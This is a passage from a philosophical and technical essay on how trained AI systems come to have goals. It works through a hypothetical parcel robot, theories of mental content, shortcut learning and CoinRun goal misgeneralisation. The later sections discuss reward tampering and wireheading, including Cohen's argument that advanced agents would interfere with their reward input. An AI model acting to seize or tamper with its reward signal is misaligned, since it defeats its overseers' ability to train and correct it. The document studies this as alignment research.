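For the parcel robot, the theory probably implies that the parcel signal represents a brown, box-shaped thing on the mat, and a good photograph might well fit that description. The signal can't represent the program's "yes", because that output is not among the signal's causes. But the robot's training undermines the argument from asymmetry. A frog that responds to images of flies where there are no flies starves, which is why the images matter only as a means of responding to flies. The program checks only images, so a robot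 that produced the right image without a parcel would have earned the same reward. We could just as well say that training favoured responding to parcels as a means of responding to images that the program accepts.

### What the signal's users need

Millikan's theory starts from the mechanisms that use a representation. A beaver that senses danger slaps its tail on the water, and nearby beavers dive. Diving usually wastes energy unless there is danger, so the presence of danger explains how this response has helped beavers survive. The splash therefore represents danger at that place and time, even if many splashes are false alarms, as long as enough past splashes coincided with real danger.

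For the frog, the user of the signal is the mechanism that shoots out the tongue. This mechanism exists because it fed frogs in the past, and it did so when the signal coincided with food. The signal therefore means that there is frog food here, and a frog that snaps at a pellet is mistaken. The theory also seems to solve the distality problem, since neither light nor retinal images feed a frog.

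However, the right image is enough to earn the parcel robot a reward. Millikan could reply that what matters is how the robot actually earned its rewards. If every one of them came by way of a parcel, then parcels belong in the explanation of its success, and a robot that stops work at a photograph has been deceived. This is a reasonable reading of the history, but it makes the content of the robot's goal depend on how we describe that history, since someone else could explain the same rewards by mentioning only the images.

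Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu makes a drawback of Millikan's view clearer. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to look at the rising sun or some red flowers. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the brain state represents the absence of snorf, and Millikan accepts this. Pietroski points out that if we planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly approach it.

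Carolyn Price defends Millikan's interpretation by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason for climbing a hill than seeing red. Perhaps it is, but where the kimu will go tomorrow depends on where they will see red. Similarly, in trained systems, a property can explain why training kept a behaviour and still be a poor guide to where that behaviour will lead.

Nicholas Shea's varitel semantics combines several of these ideas. Shea starts with outcomes that a system produces robustly, meaning in response to different inputs and in different conditions. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't meet this requirement, but one that also responds to light barely meets it. Natural selection, learning or a contribution to the system's survival must also have stabilised the outcome, or a designer must have intended it. Finally, the system must produce the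 outcome by using internal states that are related to the world in useful ways, such as by correlating with conditions in it. Each state represents the condition whose relation to that state explains how the system achieves the outcome.

This requirement helps exclude some of the nearest links. If the robot learned under changing light and with boxes of different sizes, no single pattern of pixels explains its success, whereas the signal's correlation with parcels does. However, the signal also correlated with a "yes" from the program under all those conditions. To choose parcels over the "yes", we first have to say that delivery, rather than the program's approval, is the outcome the robot has been stabilised to produce. Since Shea's account also allows functions to come from design, we could appeal to the engineers' intention to have parcels delivered. But the engineers' purposes are the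 same however the robot treats photographs, which was the earlier objection to relying on them.

### Instructions, predictions and desires

These theories work best for states that have causes in the world, but the object of a goal usually lies in the future. We also need a reason to think the delivery state is directive before we can say what it is about. Butlin (2021) points out in *Directive Content* that philosophers have paid little explicit attention to this issue. A state that leads to an action might be an instruction to perform it, or a description of the action as having a certain value.

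In the earlier example, the game-playing reinforcement learner DQN assigned 9 to moving left and 1 to firing, and moved left. Its estimate of 9 could be an instruction to move left or a prediction that moving left will lead to 9 points. Butlin sets out a Liberal View of directive content, which we might take as the default, but argues that the reasons for it are less conclusive than they first appear. Butlin also sees much in favor of an alternative, the Strict View.

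Ward places Butlin among philosophers who think a representation is more directive the more tightly it is connected to behaviour. A common explanation uses David Lewis's signalling games, in which a sender observes the world and sends a signal to a receiver, who then acts. The signal is an instruction if the receiver always responds to it in the same way, and more like a report if the receiver weighs it up and acts differently in different situations. By this standard, DQN's estimates look like reports, since the network compares several of them before acting, while the result of the comparison looks like an instruction.

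Ward requires that a directive state be able to reach its outcome through different behaviours, and suggests that this can be reconciled with the view above if the state is tightly tied to an outcome but not to any particular movement. The delivery state fits this description. If we treat DQN's estimates as reports, their content may well concern future points, but this wouldn't show that points are DQN's goal, because a system can predict points without wanting them.

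Radical enactivists would say that there is no content to find. They want cognitive science to give up representations, and they often cite the control of action as something that works without them. Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021), in *From Fly Detectors to Action Control*, respond that research on motor control uses reinforcement learning algorithms and can be interpreted in representational terms. That such an interpretation is possible doesn't tell us which content to assign. Ward notes that Rusanen, Lappi, Kuokkanen and Pekkanen have also claimed that we lack a philosophical account of rewards and representations of value.

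David Papineau argues that a desire is about the effect that explains why evolution or learning favoured the ability to form desires of that type. In individual learning, this is typically something that rewarded us in the past. Papineau then explains belief in terms of desire. If a desire for food and a belief lead me to look in the fridge, the belief is that there is food in the fridge, because that is what must be true for my action to satisfy the desire.

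Some desires are entirely new, which is the obvious difficulty for this account and for Millikan's account of desires. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John wants to bury his broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree, and no such desire has ever benefited him or his ancestors. Other desires, such as a wish for sunny weather, can't contribute to their own fulfillment.

Millikan argues that a state can get its function from the mechanism that produced it, even if the state is new. A chameleon's skin may take on a pattern that no chameleon has had before, and the pattern still has the function of hiding the animal from predators. In the same way, even a desire to climb Mount Everest backwards can have a function. Papineau could say that new desires recombine concepts that got their content from older desires. A robot that can follow instructions but has only ever delivered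 parcels to the mat could want one on the roof only if something like this were true of it.

Papineau's account of belief adapts success semantics, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1927 and was developed by J. T. Whyte in 1990. It holds that a belief is true under the conditions that make actions based on it succeed. Similarly, a desire is about whatever brings the action to a satisfied end. We can test this by watching what switches the delivery state off. It switches off when the parcel signal appears, but also when someone lays down a photograph or the battery goes flat. Ludwig Wittgenstein raised the same objection to an earlier theory of this sort. If I want an apple and someone takes away my appetite by punching me in the stomach, it doesn't follow that I wanted the punch. We can exclude the punch by counting only normal or satisfying endings, but then we need some other way to decide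 which endings those are.

### The selected effect in a training run

Under Papineau's rule, we choose the effect that explains why training kept a state. The rule seems well suited to reinforcement learning, where an algorithm visibly keeps some behaviour and discards the rest. But suppose the robot makes 10,000 successful deliveries during training. Each time, the delivery state puts a parcel on the mat, gets a "yes" and earns a reward. These three effects have identical records, so the records can't show which one explains why training kept the state.

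The program also makes some errors. On 30 other occasions it mistakes a patch of sunlight for a parcel and outputs "yes". On 20 occasions glare hides a real parcel and the program outputs "no". The algorithm strengthens the robot's behaviour after the sunlight but not after the hidden parcels. The changes in the weights always follow the program's output, and parcels affect the weights only through that output. If we apply the rule strictly, the robot's goal is to get a "yes", or perhaps a reward.

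The argument for this conclusion is too general. It relies on no facts about the robot's network, so it would also show that every system trained this way has approval or reward as its goal. A similar argument about evolution would show that hunger is a desire for descendants, since natural selection kept hunger only because eating helped our ancestors have descendants.

Biologists are familiar with the fact that selection can favour a trait for several effects in the same causal chain. In one of Neander's examples, selection favours a changed form of haemoglobin in antelopes because it increases their oxygen uptake. This lets them reach higher ground, where richer summer pasture improves their health and helps them have more offspring. Selection favoured the haemoglobin for all of these effects, so asking what it was selected for does not pick out a single one.

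Papineau's later solution is to take the most immediate effect that is specific to the item. We divide the process into parts until we reach one that we don't analyse further, and then ask what that part contributes. The desire for food contributes getting food, while other parts handle digestion and reproduction. Likewise, the delivery state contributes a parcel on the mat, while the camera, the program and the training computer produce the later effects. This removes the "yes" and the reward from the robot's goal, although critics doubt that it removes all the indeterminacy. It also doesn't separate parcels from things that look like parcels, because in the successful deliveries the arrival of a parcel was the same event as the arrival of a parcel-like thing.

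| Theory | Likely verdict on the robot | Further fact that matters |
|---|---|---|
| Fodor | The look of a parcel | Whether it can recognise parcels in indefinitely many ways |
| Dretske | Nothing determinate beyond the image | Whether it can learn new cues for the same thing |
| Neander | A brown, box-shaped thing on the mat | Which features its visual states respond to |
| Millikan | A parcel, if parcels explain its past success | How it came to earn its rewards |
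| Shea | A parcel, if delivery is the stabilised outcome | Which correlation explains success in varied conditions |
| Papineau | Something parcel-like on the mat | Where the delivery state's own contribution ends |
| Success semantics | Whatever normally ends its efforts | What makes it stop, and which endings count as normal |

Some philosophers would leave the remaining choice open. Bergman argues that the frog's signal has no fully precise content, and that this is no more troubling than ordinary vagueness. That may be right for the frog, but engineers can partly control how much remains open. They could occasionally put photographs on the mat during training and have a person check for a real parcel before any reward is given. Parcels and photographs would then affect the weights differently, which would give theories that appeal to history a basis for distinguishing them. Otherwise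 someone has to separate the possible goals after training, as researchers did when they moved a coin that a game-playing agent had always found at the end of the level.

We can't tell whether the robot has made a mistake just from seeing it stop at a photograph of a parcel. Millikan can say that it wanted a parcel and was fooled, and Neander can say that it correctly detected a brown, box-shaped thing. What it does next is more informative. Suppose it has a touch sensor, nudges the photograph, feels no box and goes back for a parcel. Stopping then looks like an error that it corrected, which gives us some reason to think its goal was about more than how a parcel looks. If it stays where it is instead, a goal about appearances fits its behaviour better.

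## How training chooses between features that always occur together

During the parcel robot's training, a parcel was on the mat exactly when a parcel-like shape was in the camera's image, so a network that responded to the parcel would have received the same feedback as one that responded to the shape.

Training still ends with one particular set of weights, which determines the network's output for a given photograph. We can follow this process from start to finish in a network with only two weights.

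### Two inputs and one unit

Suppose the engineers put scales under the mat. Call the reading from the scales x₁, and call the output of a brown-box detector attached to the camera x₂. A single unit combines them:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The engineers want the unit to output x₁, and they train it by supervised learning with both weights starting at zero. In every training example, x₂ happens to equal a·x₁, where a is a fixed number. The loss on one example is half the squared error:

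L = ½(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ − x₁)²

If we write e for the error inside the brackets, the gradient is e·x₁ for the first weight and e·x₂, or a·e·x₁, for the second. Each step therefore moves w₂ exactly a times as far as w₁. Since both start at zero, w₂ = a·w₁ throughout training. The weights stop moving when the error reaches zero, which happens when w₁ + a·w₂ = 1. Putting these two equations together gives

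w₁ = 1/(1 + a²) and w₂ = a/(1 + a²)

Training proceeds as follows when a is 3, the step size is 0.05, and every example has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3.

| | w₁ | w₂ | Output (target 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After 1 step | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| After 2 steps | 0.075 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| After many steps | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |

The engineers asked for the reading from the scales, and the unit now gives it perfectly. But the scales supply 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 of the output, while the detector supplies 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. A photograph that weighs almost nothing but sets off the detector gets an output of about 0.9, and a parcel in green packaging that the detector misses gets 0.1. The unit has learned a mixture of the two features, and each contributes in proportion to the square of its signal strength.

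Other weights would have fitted the examples just as well, such as 1 and 0, which use only the scales, or 0 and ⅓, which use only the detector. Gradient descent finds the pair that fits and is closest to where it started. If it had started at 1 and 0, there would have been no error and the weights would never have moved. The result also depends on the arbitrary choice of units. If the scales gave numbers ten times as large and the target stayed the same, the scales would supply about 92% of the output instead of 10%.

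If one example in a hundred is a green parcel, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, only the weights 1 and 0 fit all the examples. Gradient descent will eventually reach them, but correcting the mixture is about 1,100 times slower than learning it was, because so few examples move the weights in that direction.

### Which features deep networks find easy

The two-weight unit shows that perfect performance in training does not reveal what a system responds to, and that the starting point and the strength of a signal can determine this. A deep network may divide its response in different proportions, because it builds its own features from pixels or words, and some are much easier to build than others. Researchers use the term simplicity bias for the tendency of trained networks to settle on simple functions, and shortcut learning for reliance on an easy feature that stops working outside training.

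Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the right label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They generated data with two features and varied both properties. In one set of runs, the less reliable feature was right 85% of the time, against 90% for the other, but its signal was 64 times as strong. The networks relied on the stronger feature more than an ideal classifier would have, and deeper networks did so more. Linear models showed little of this bias. This doesn't contradict the example above, because the features in these data sometimes disagreed, and a linear model can learn from the disagreements. Adding a single layer of nonlinear units produced the bias despite those disagreements.

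One explanation is gradient starvation. In the two-weight unit, both updates contain the same error e, so once the detector has removed most of the error, little remains to strengthen the connection from the scales. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) uses this to explain why image networks trained on textures rely on a few coarse patterns, even though the fine detail predicts the label better.

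Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, try to predict when a network will switch from an easy feature to one that predicts better. They treat learning as compression. Describing the labels with a rule takes a fixed number of bits for the rule, plus some bits for every example it predicts imperfectly. Suppose a simple rule takes 100 bits plus half a bit per example, while a complicated rule takes 1,100 bits and nothing extra per example. Beyond 2,000 examples, the complicated rule gives the shorter description. They tested the idea on images of handwritten digits that also carried two other clues to the label, an easy one in the colour and a hard one in a watermark. Across their settings, the predicted and actual switching points had a correlation of 0.976. More data did not always help, because with enough of it the networks switched from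 the digits to the watermarks, which would mislead them on other data.

On this account, if two features always occur together, more examples of the same kind would never give training a reason to choose the more complicated rule, because both rules waste the same number of bits per example. Ten million more ordinary deliveries would not change the robot's goal from things that look like parcels to parcels themselves.

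### CoinRun

The best-known demonstration of the problem for goals uses CoinRun, a simple platform game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 generated levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. The researchers then moved the coin to random places within reach. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. The researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a system keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them to pursue something other than what its designers intended.

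An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it quite often, because the coin tends to lie in its path. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later rerun of the experiment, the agent didn't seek out the coin but still collected it in 59.13% of the test levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with an invisible coin, and the agent earned almost the same reward as with a visible one.

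The coin may have had a slight influence, as the scales did in the two-weight unit. In the original experiment, agents missed the coin less often than a policy that couldn't see it would have. But the evidence is weak, because the small surplus in the rerun could reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on mixtures of levels. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of them greatly improved the results, and larger shares helped more. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect it wherever it was.

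It is often hard to say in advance which of two features is easier to learn. The agent may have learned to go right because that was easier than learning to seek the coin, since going right helps at almost every step, whereas the coin is a small object that matters only at the end. In a maze experiment, though, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so its behaviour followed colour more than shape, which few people would have predicted with much confidence.

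### Following the wrong partner

Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it wasn't told. During training it often had a partner, a program that visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the partner with one that used a wrong order. The agent followed this one too, was penalised repeatedly, and did far worse than a random policy. Its past rewards were among its inputs, so it had the information it needed to stop. Following the partner had always brought reward in training, but when the two no longer occurred together, the agent kept following the partner.

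The same thing can happen without any change in a network's weights. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large language model, a prompt with ten examples of arithmetic expressions. Each contained exactly two unknown quantities, and the model was supposed to ask the user for their values before answering. When they asked for 6 + 2, the model replied "What's 6?" and gave the answer only after the user told it. "Ask for any unknown values" and "ask something before answering" fit all ten examples equally well, so what the model had learned before the prompt determined which rule it followed.

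### Predicting and changing what a goal attaches to

The 2% that was enough in CoinRun doesn't carry over to other tasks. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied the share of levels that distinguish the intended goal from an easier substitute in several games. In one, a mouse looks for cheese that is nearly always in the top left corner of a maze. With ordinary training, the mouse kept heading for the corner until the cheese was somewhere else in about 10% of levels. A game with keys and chests needed a similar share, while 1% was enough in a game where the cheese usually lay on a dish.

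They also prove that including a few levels where the features do not occur together is not guaranteed to help. If returns range from 0 to 1 and these exceptions make up 1% of levels, ignoring them lowers the average return by at most 0.01. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score can therefore produce an agent that pursues the substitute everywhere.

Their remedy is to choose training levels by regret, the gap between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent gets. A mouse that ignores displaced cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese has been moved, so the training program selects those levels more often. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods they tried worked when only 1% of the original levels had the cheese elsewhere. The strongest method worked in all three games with far fewer such levels, but it relied on an exact calculation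 of the best possible return. In the game with keys and chests, one method that had to estimate this return did worse than ordinary training.

This would not fix the parcel robot as it stands. The camera program outputs "yes" for a photograph on the mat, so a robot that stops at the photograph has no regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is right in the unusual cases, but here it is wrong.

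Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, attempt to predict what an agent will pursue from its training history. They trained 298 agents to find objects with a particular colour and shape in small mazes, some with one target and others with two targets in succession. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, many of them unfamiliar, and recorded which it reached first. Some of the patterns were these:

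- Agents usually followed shape more than colour, the opposite of the agent that went for the yellow gem.
- An agent that had learned to pursue a feature often continued to do so after training on a different target.
- If the second target shared a feature with the first, the agent learned less about the second target's new feature.

Brown and Young reproduce these patterns with a model of ten numbers per agent, although each agent's network had 4.8 million weights. Training on a target moves the ten numbers from where earlier training left them to the nearest point at which the target is attractive enough. The two-weight unit follows the same rule, except that "nearest" here also depends on how readily the network learns each feature. The model also explains why an established feature limits how much the network learns about a new one, since little error remains to correct.

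When they fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, it predicted the preferences of agents with two stages well, but a version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well. They also had to work out how readily the network learns each feature from the behaviour of similar agents. They studied only one type of network in one type of maze. The method forecasts from known cases, so the engineers couldn't yet use it to predict what a new robot would pursue.

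Researchers can try to influence which feature a language model learns by first training it on documents that explain the behaviour it will be taught. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a small model on documents that attributed an assistant's cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, and another copy on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on the same conversations, in which the assistant expressed these preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards the first copy tended to favour cheaper options in art, fashion and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The cheese preferences fitted both values equally well, so the earlier documents must have caused the difference.

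It isn't clear how well this survives further training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested different documents, about aligned and misaligned AI systems. Their effects tended to disappear after the model was trained for reasoning, and did not carry over to more realistic tests. The documents in the cheese experiment may have had more effect because they explained specific behaviour that the model then practised. But the cheese models were small and weren't trained for reasoning, so the two results are hard to compare directly.

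### A goal or a reflex

"It wanted to go right" may be only our interpretation of what the CoinRun agent did. A network that pressed right, and jumped whenever something was in the way, would behave much the same. Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation allows for this, because it requires only that behaviour be consistent with a goal, not that the system have an inner representation of the goal or a desire for it.

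Some experiments can show that a description of an agent's goal is wrong. Langosco and colleagues tested whether the CoinRun agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right. The critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward during training, had given its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a visible coin made no noticeable difference. If we had inferred the agent's goal from the critic, we would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

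This experiment suggests that the agent learned "right" rather than "the wall", but it leaves open whether what it learned is a goal or a reflex. Langosco and colleagues also propose a test to distinguish those two. It compares how probable a path would be for an agent pursuing some goal and for a device with fixed responses. In a simple grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path leading efficiently to the wrong square came from an agent. The probability was 0.0674 for a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route.

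But the researchers had constructed these paths themselves to imitate different kinds of failure. Their devices could also respond only to the square directly ahead, and a reflex that responds to the whole screen could explain much more. The calculation also quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

Brown and Young's agents provide somewhat better evidence. For each agent, a single ranking of objects correctly predicted which of two objects the agent would reach more often, for about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the ranking. This is evidence that the agents' behaviour was not a jumble of unrelated habits. However, a network that steered towards whichever object its detectors responded to most strongly would also have a consistent ranking.

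It would help to build CoinRun levels in which the route to the right-hand end leads left for a while. An agent that turned back, found a way round and then continued would be reaching the same outcome through different behaviour, which is what Ward requires of a directive state. An agent with only a reflex to press right would get stuck. The levels would have to be unfamiliar enough that the agent couldn't have learned the detour as a habit.

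We could also look inside the network. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses the term "internally-represented goals" for learned representations that act as a reward model, even in systems that do not plan with an explicit one. If the CoinRun agent has such a representation, changing it should send the agent to a different place by whatever route the level requires. Researchers later redirected a maze-running network in a similar way by changing its activations. If changing the representation only makes the CoinRun agent press a different button, a reflex is the better explanation.

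## Whether reinforcement learning produces a goal of getting reward

If the parcel robot has a goal and not just a set of reflexes, the goal might be reward itself. Textbooks describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a numerical signal, which makes it easy to conclude that the trained system wants the signal.

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out what conditions goals would have to meet for this to be true, without affirming or refuting it outright. Even if the hypothesis is true, we can't infer from it what a particular robot wants. A robot that wants parcels on the mat would maximise some reward function, but not necessarily the one its engineers wrote.

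Legg and Hutter make reward part of their definition of an agent in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*. They add a channel that signals how good the agent's situation is, and define the agent's goal as getting as much reward as possible through it. The goal is always to get reward, but the environment determines what produces it. The ideal agent pursues reward by definition, so we need a further argument to show that training produces anything like such an agent.

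### What every rewarded action had in common

The best such argument relies on the variety of training tasks. Suppose the engineers train the robot on 20 tasks, such as delivering parcels, sweeping the floor and stacking pallets. A habit of looking for brown boxes helps with only a few of these, but a habit of working out what will earn a reward, and then doing it, could help with all of them, because reward is the one thing every reinforced action had in common.

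Suppose a robot is trained on 20 tasks with 50 rewarded episodes each, and in one out of ten of those episodes it first works out what will earn a reward. A habit that is useful in only one task is used in at most 50 rewarded episodes, while thinking about reward occurs in 100. If there were only one task, the habit could still be used in up to 50 rewarded episodes, but thinking about reward would occur in only 5.

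*Physics of RL*, a 2026 essay, turns this idea into a mathematical model. Each attempt at a task either includes reasoning about reward or doesn't, and both kinds of attempt can eventually reach a perfect score. The system improves faster at whichever kind it makes more often, and improvement on one task carries over to similar tasks. With one task, reasoning about reward can take over if it is more successful from the start, or if it improves fast enough to catch up. With more tasks, it can take over even if it is very rare at first, but the rarer it is, the more varied the tasks have to be. The boundary between the cases where it takes over and those where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes.

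The result depends on the untested assumptions that reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and that it carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skill does. One commenter objected that such reasoning also adds work. A robot that has worked out that a neat stack of pallets will earn a reward still has to learn how to stack pallets, so it might as well learn only that. Skills unrelated to reward, such as arithmetic, are also useful in many tasks.

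The author also said that the model doesn't specify what "reward" means to the system. The system might think about what the grader wants, what will change its weights, or which number is in a particular memory location. So even if the argument from variety works, it shows only that the goal is about something near the end of the causal chain, without identifying what.

### Reward as a message about the goal

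Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They consider an idealised agent that learns its goal from its observations. When people send it a large reward to show that they are satisfied with something in the world, it may conclude that they were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself. They point out that no observation can refute this conclusion.

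Cohen explains the argument in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Imagine a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as reward. The agent can form two hypotheses:

- The reward equals the number on the box. Cohen calls this the distal model.
- The reward equals the number that the camera sees. This is the proximal model.

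Both models fit everything that has happened so far. But if the agent holds a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera, the reward will match the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model. In the warehouse, a photograph of a parcel on the mat would have the same effect. Cohen takes the two terms from philosophers' discussions of the distality problem.

Cohen assumes that an advanced agent would think of hypotheses about what produces its reward at least as well as people do, would see the value of testing them, and could test them without losing much. These assumptions can fail. For a chess program, the idea that winning produces reward is far simpler than the idea that a computer on Earth is simulating a game and recording the result, and the program can do little to test the second idea by moving pieces. But where the problem does arise, it is hard to remove.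 If engineers add a button that cancels the reward whenever the agent interferes with the camera, the proximal model becomes "the number the camera sees, unless someone presses the button", which again fits the evidence.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that the agent is already trying to get whatever the reward turns out to be. A robot that wanted parcels on the mat could run the same test, find that photographs earn rewards, and go on delivering parcels.

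Cohen would answer that better training algorithms will get rid of such robots. People do many things other than maximise their number of descendants, but Cohen attributes this to evolution being slow and learning only from real lives. It has had no time to adapt us to sperm banks, for example. A training algorithm with a model of the world could simulate such cases and adjust the system before they occurred. This seems right, but the result would depend on how the algorithm scored those cases. The robot would learn to accept photographs on the mat if the algorithm counted simulated ones as deliveries, and to reject them if it counted them as failures.

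### What reinforcement strengthens

People who hold the opposing view point out that training uses reward to adjust the robot's weights, but the robot itself never receives the reward. Vladimir Mikulik summed up their position in the slogan "Utility ≠ Reward", where "utility" means whatever the trained system aims at. Steven Byrnes takes up the slogan in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*.

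This suggests a distinction between a system that has its own representation of a goal and one that tracks the reward signal and pursues whatever earns reward. The two might be indistinguishable until the engineers started rewarding an empty mat instead of deliveries. A robot that tracked the signal would then clear the mat as soon as it noticed the change, while one whose own goal was delivery would keep delivering until training changed its weights.

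A network could pursue reward without direct access to it, though some people conclude otherwise. People pursue posthumous fame, which they will never experience. But access may make a network more likely to care about reward. Suppose our ancestors had evolved with a small light at the edge of their vision that came on whenever they did something that increased their number of descendants. They might well have come to care about the light. A robot that received its rewards as inputs might come to care about them too. This is not inevitable, since the agent that followed the wrong partner round the coloured spheres had its past rewards among its inputs and still kept losing points.

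The best-known case for the opposing view is a 2022 essay, which argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and that these are mostly about the task. Just before a delivery, the robot's network is processing images of the parcel, the mat and a pallet in the way. The reward makes similar processing more likely to lead to similar movements next time, but it does not create thoughts about reward where there were none. If a wall turned blue after every delivery, few people would expect the robot to deliver parcels for the sake of blue walls. The essay argues that there is no more reason to expect the robot to deliver them for the sake of reward.

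The common argument that enough training will make a system seek reward anyway holds only if the system explores thoroughly. Some theorems guarantee that a reinforcement learner will arrive at the policy that earns the most reward under that condition, but real learners don't try everything. A person doesn't become addicted to a drug they have never taken, however rewarding it would be. Similarly, a robot that never alters the reward number in the training computer is never reinforced for altering it.

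A robot that wanted parcels delivered and understood its own training might even avoid that reward, because it could foresee that altering the number would turn it into a robot that alters numbers. Like Cohen's, this argument only works for a robot that already has the goal in question.

The 2022 essay defines a reward optimiser as a system that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward, whether or not it explicitly represents reward. The essay doesn't claim that such systems are impossible, and it accepts that people care to some extent about something like reward. If offered either pizza without pleasure or the pleasure without pizza, most people would probably choose the pleasure.

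### How an agent that plans assigns credit

The essay was mainly about algorithms that adjust a policy directly. Byrnes considers agents that also have a world model, an internal representation of their environment and how it changes. Such an agent predicts the outcome of each plan and chooses the plan it rates as most desirable. It can't look up how much reward an imagined plan would earn, so it uses estimates it has learned from past rewards. Byrnes calls these estimates the agent's desires.

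A separate procedure adjusts the agent's desires to match reward. If the agent gives an outcome 10 points and the reward is −5, the procedure lowers the value of whatever the agent was thinking about at the time. Byrnes compares the procedure to a little demon that edits the agent's desires without understanding what they mean. The agent and the demon together form a system that maximises reward, but the part that makes plans wants whatever the edits have made desirable.

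An agent that knows enough about itself will have a concept of its own reward signal, and reinforcement learning can make that concept desirable like any other. Byrnes calls the result wireheading. He distinguishes a weak form, in which the agent wants more reward, other things being equal, from a strong form, in which it wants nothing else. Byrnes thinks almost all humans have at most the weak form, and he describes three influences on whether an agent develops a wireheading drive.

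Timing is one factor, because credit may go mainly to whatever the agent was thinking about shortly before the reward prediction error. The parcel settles on the mat at the right moment to get credit, while the reward signal comes slightly too late, although the robot might already be expecting the reward.

Another influence, which Byrnes calls "Finders Keepers", is that the first concept to predict a reward keeps the credit. For example, a child learns early that eating candy is rewarding. Later the child learns that certain brain signals accompany the experience, but this knowledge doesn't by itself make the signals attractive, because the concept of candy already predicts the reward and there is no prediction error left to correct.

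We can put numbers on this. Suppose each delivery earns a reward of 1, and the robot moves its prediction half of the way towards the reward each time:

V ← V + 0.5 × (1 − V)

At first only the concept "parcel on the mat" is available to take the credit.

| Rewarded trial | Error | Prediction afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.938 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.969 |

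The robot acquires the concept "the reward signal" before the sixth trial, when the remaining error is only about 0.03. If both concepts are active and their values add up to the prediction, the new one gains half of that error, or about 0.016. If both had been available from the first trial, each would have gained 0.5. Psychologists who study animal learning call this effect blocking. It is closely related to the gradient starvation seen in the two-weight unit.

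Blocking protects the older concept only while its predictions are accurate. Suppose the robot finds a photograph on the mat, recognises it as a photograph, and gets a reward of 1 anyway. The concept "parcel on the mat" is inactive, so if the robot has its reward signal in mind, it predicts a reward of only 0.016. The error is about 0.98, and the value of "the reward signal" rises to about 0.51 in a single trial. Other active concepts, such as "photograph", would gain value too. This resembles the experiment that Cohen expects advanced agents to carry out, but a robot that wanted parcels might come across the photograph only by accident.

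The remaining influence is a possible bias towards concepts that are simple functions of sensory input, though Byrnes is less certain how this works. In the parcel robot, it would favour the look of a parcel over the parcel itself, and reward only if reward had a simple sign, such as a lamp that lit up with every "yes". Byrnes concludes that a robot whose trainer uses a remote control to reward it may or may not want to grab the remote.

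### Systems that plan over predicted reward

Some critics think this underestimates planning. AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess, searches through sequences of moves and uses a neural network to estimate how good the resulting positions are. The search corrects the network's mistakes, and if it ran long enough to reach the end of every possible game, the choice of move would depend only on real wins and losses. When they are ahead, Go programs of this type will give up territory to make the win safer, because their reward depends on winning and not on the margin. On this view, the network merely stores the results of earlier searches, and the system as a whole optimises reward.

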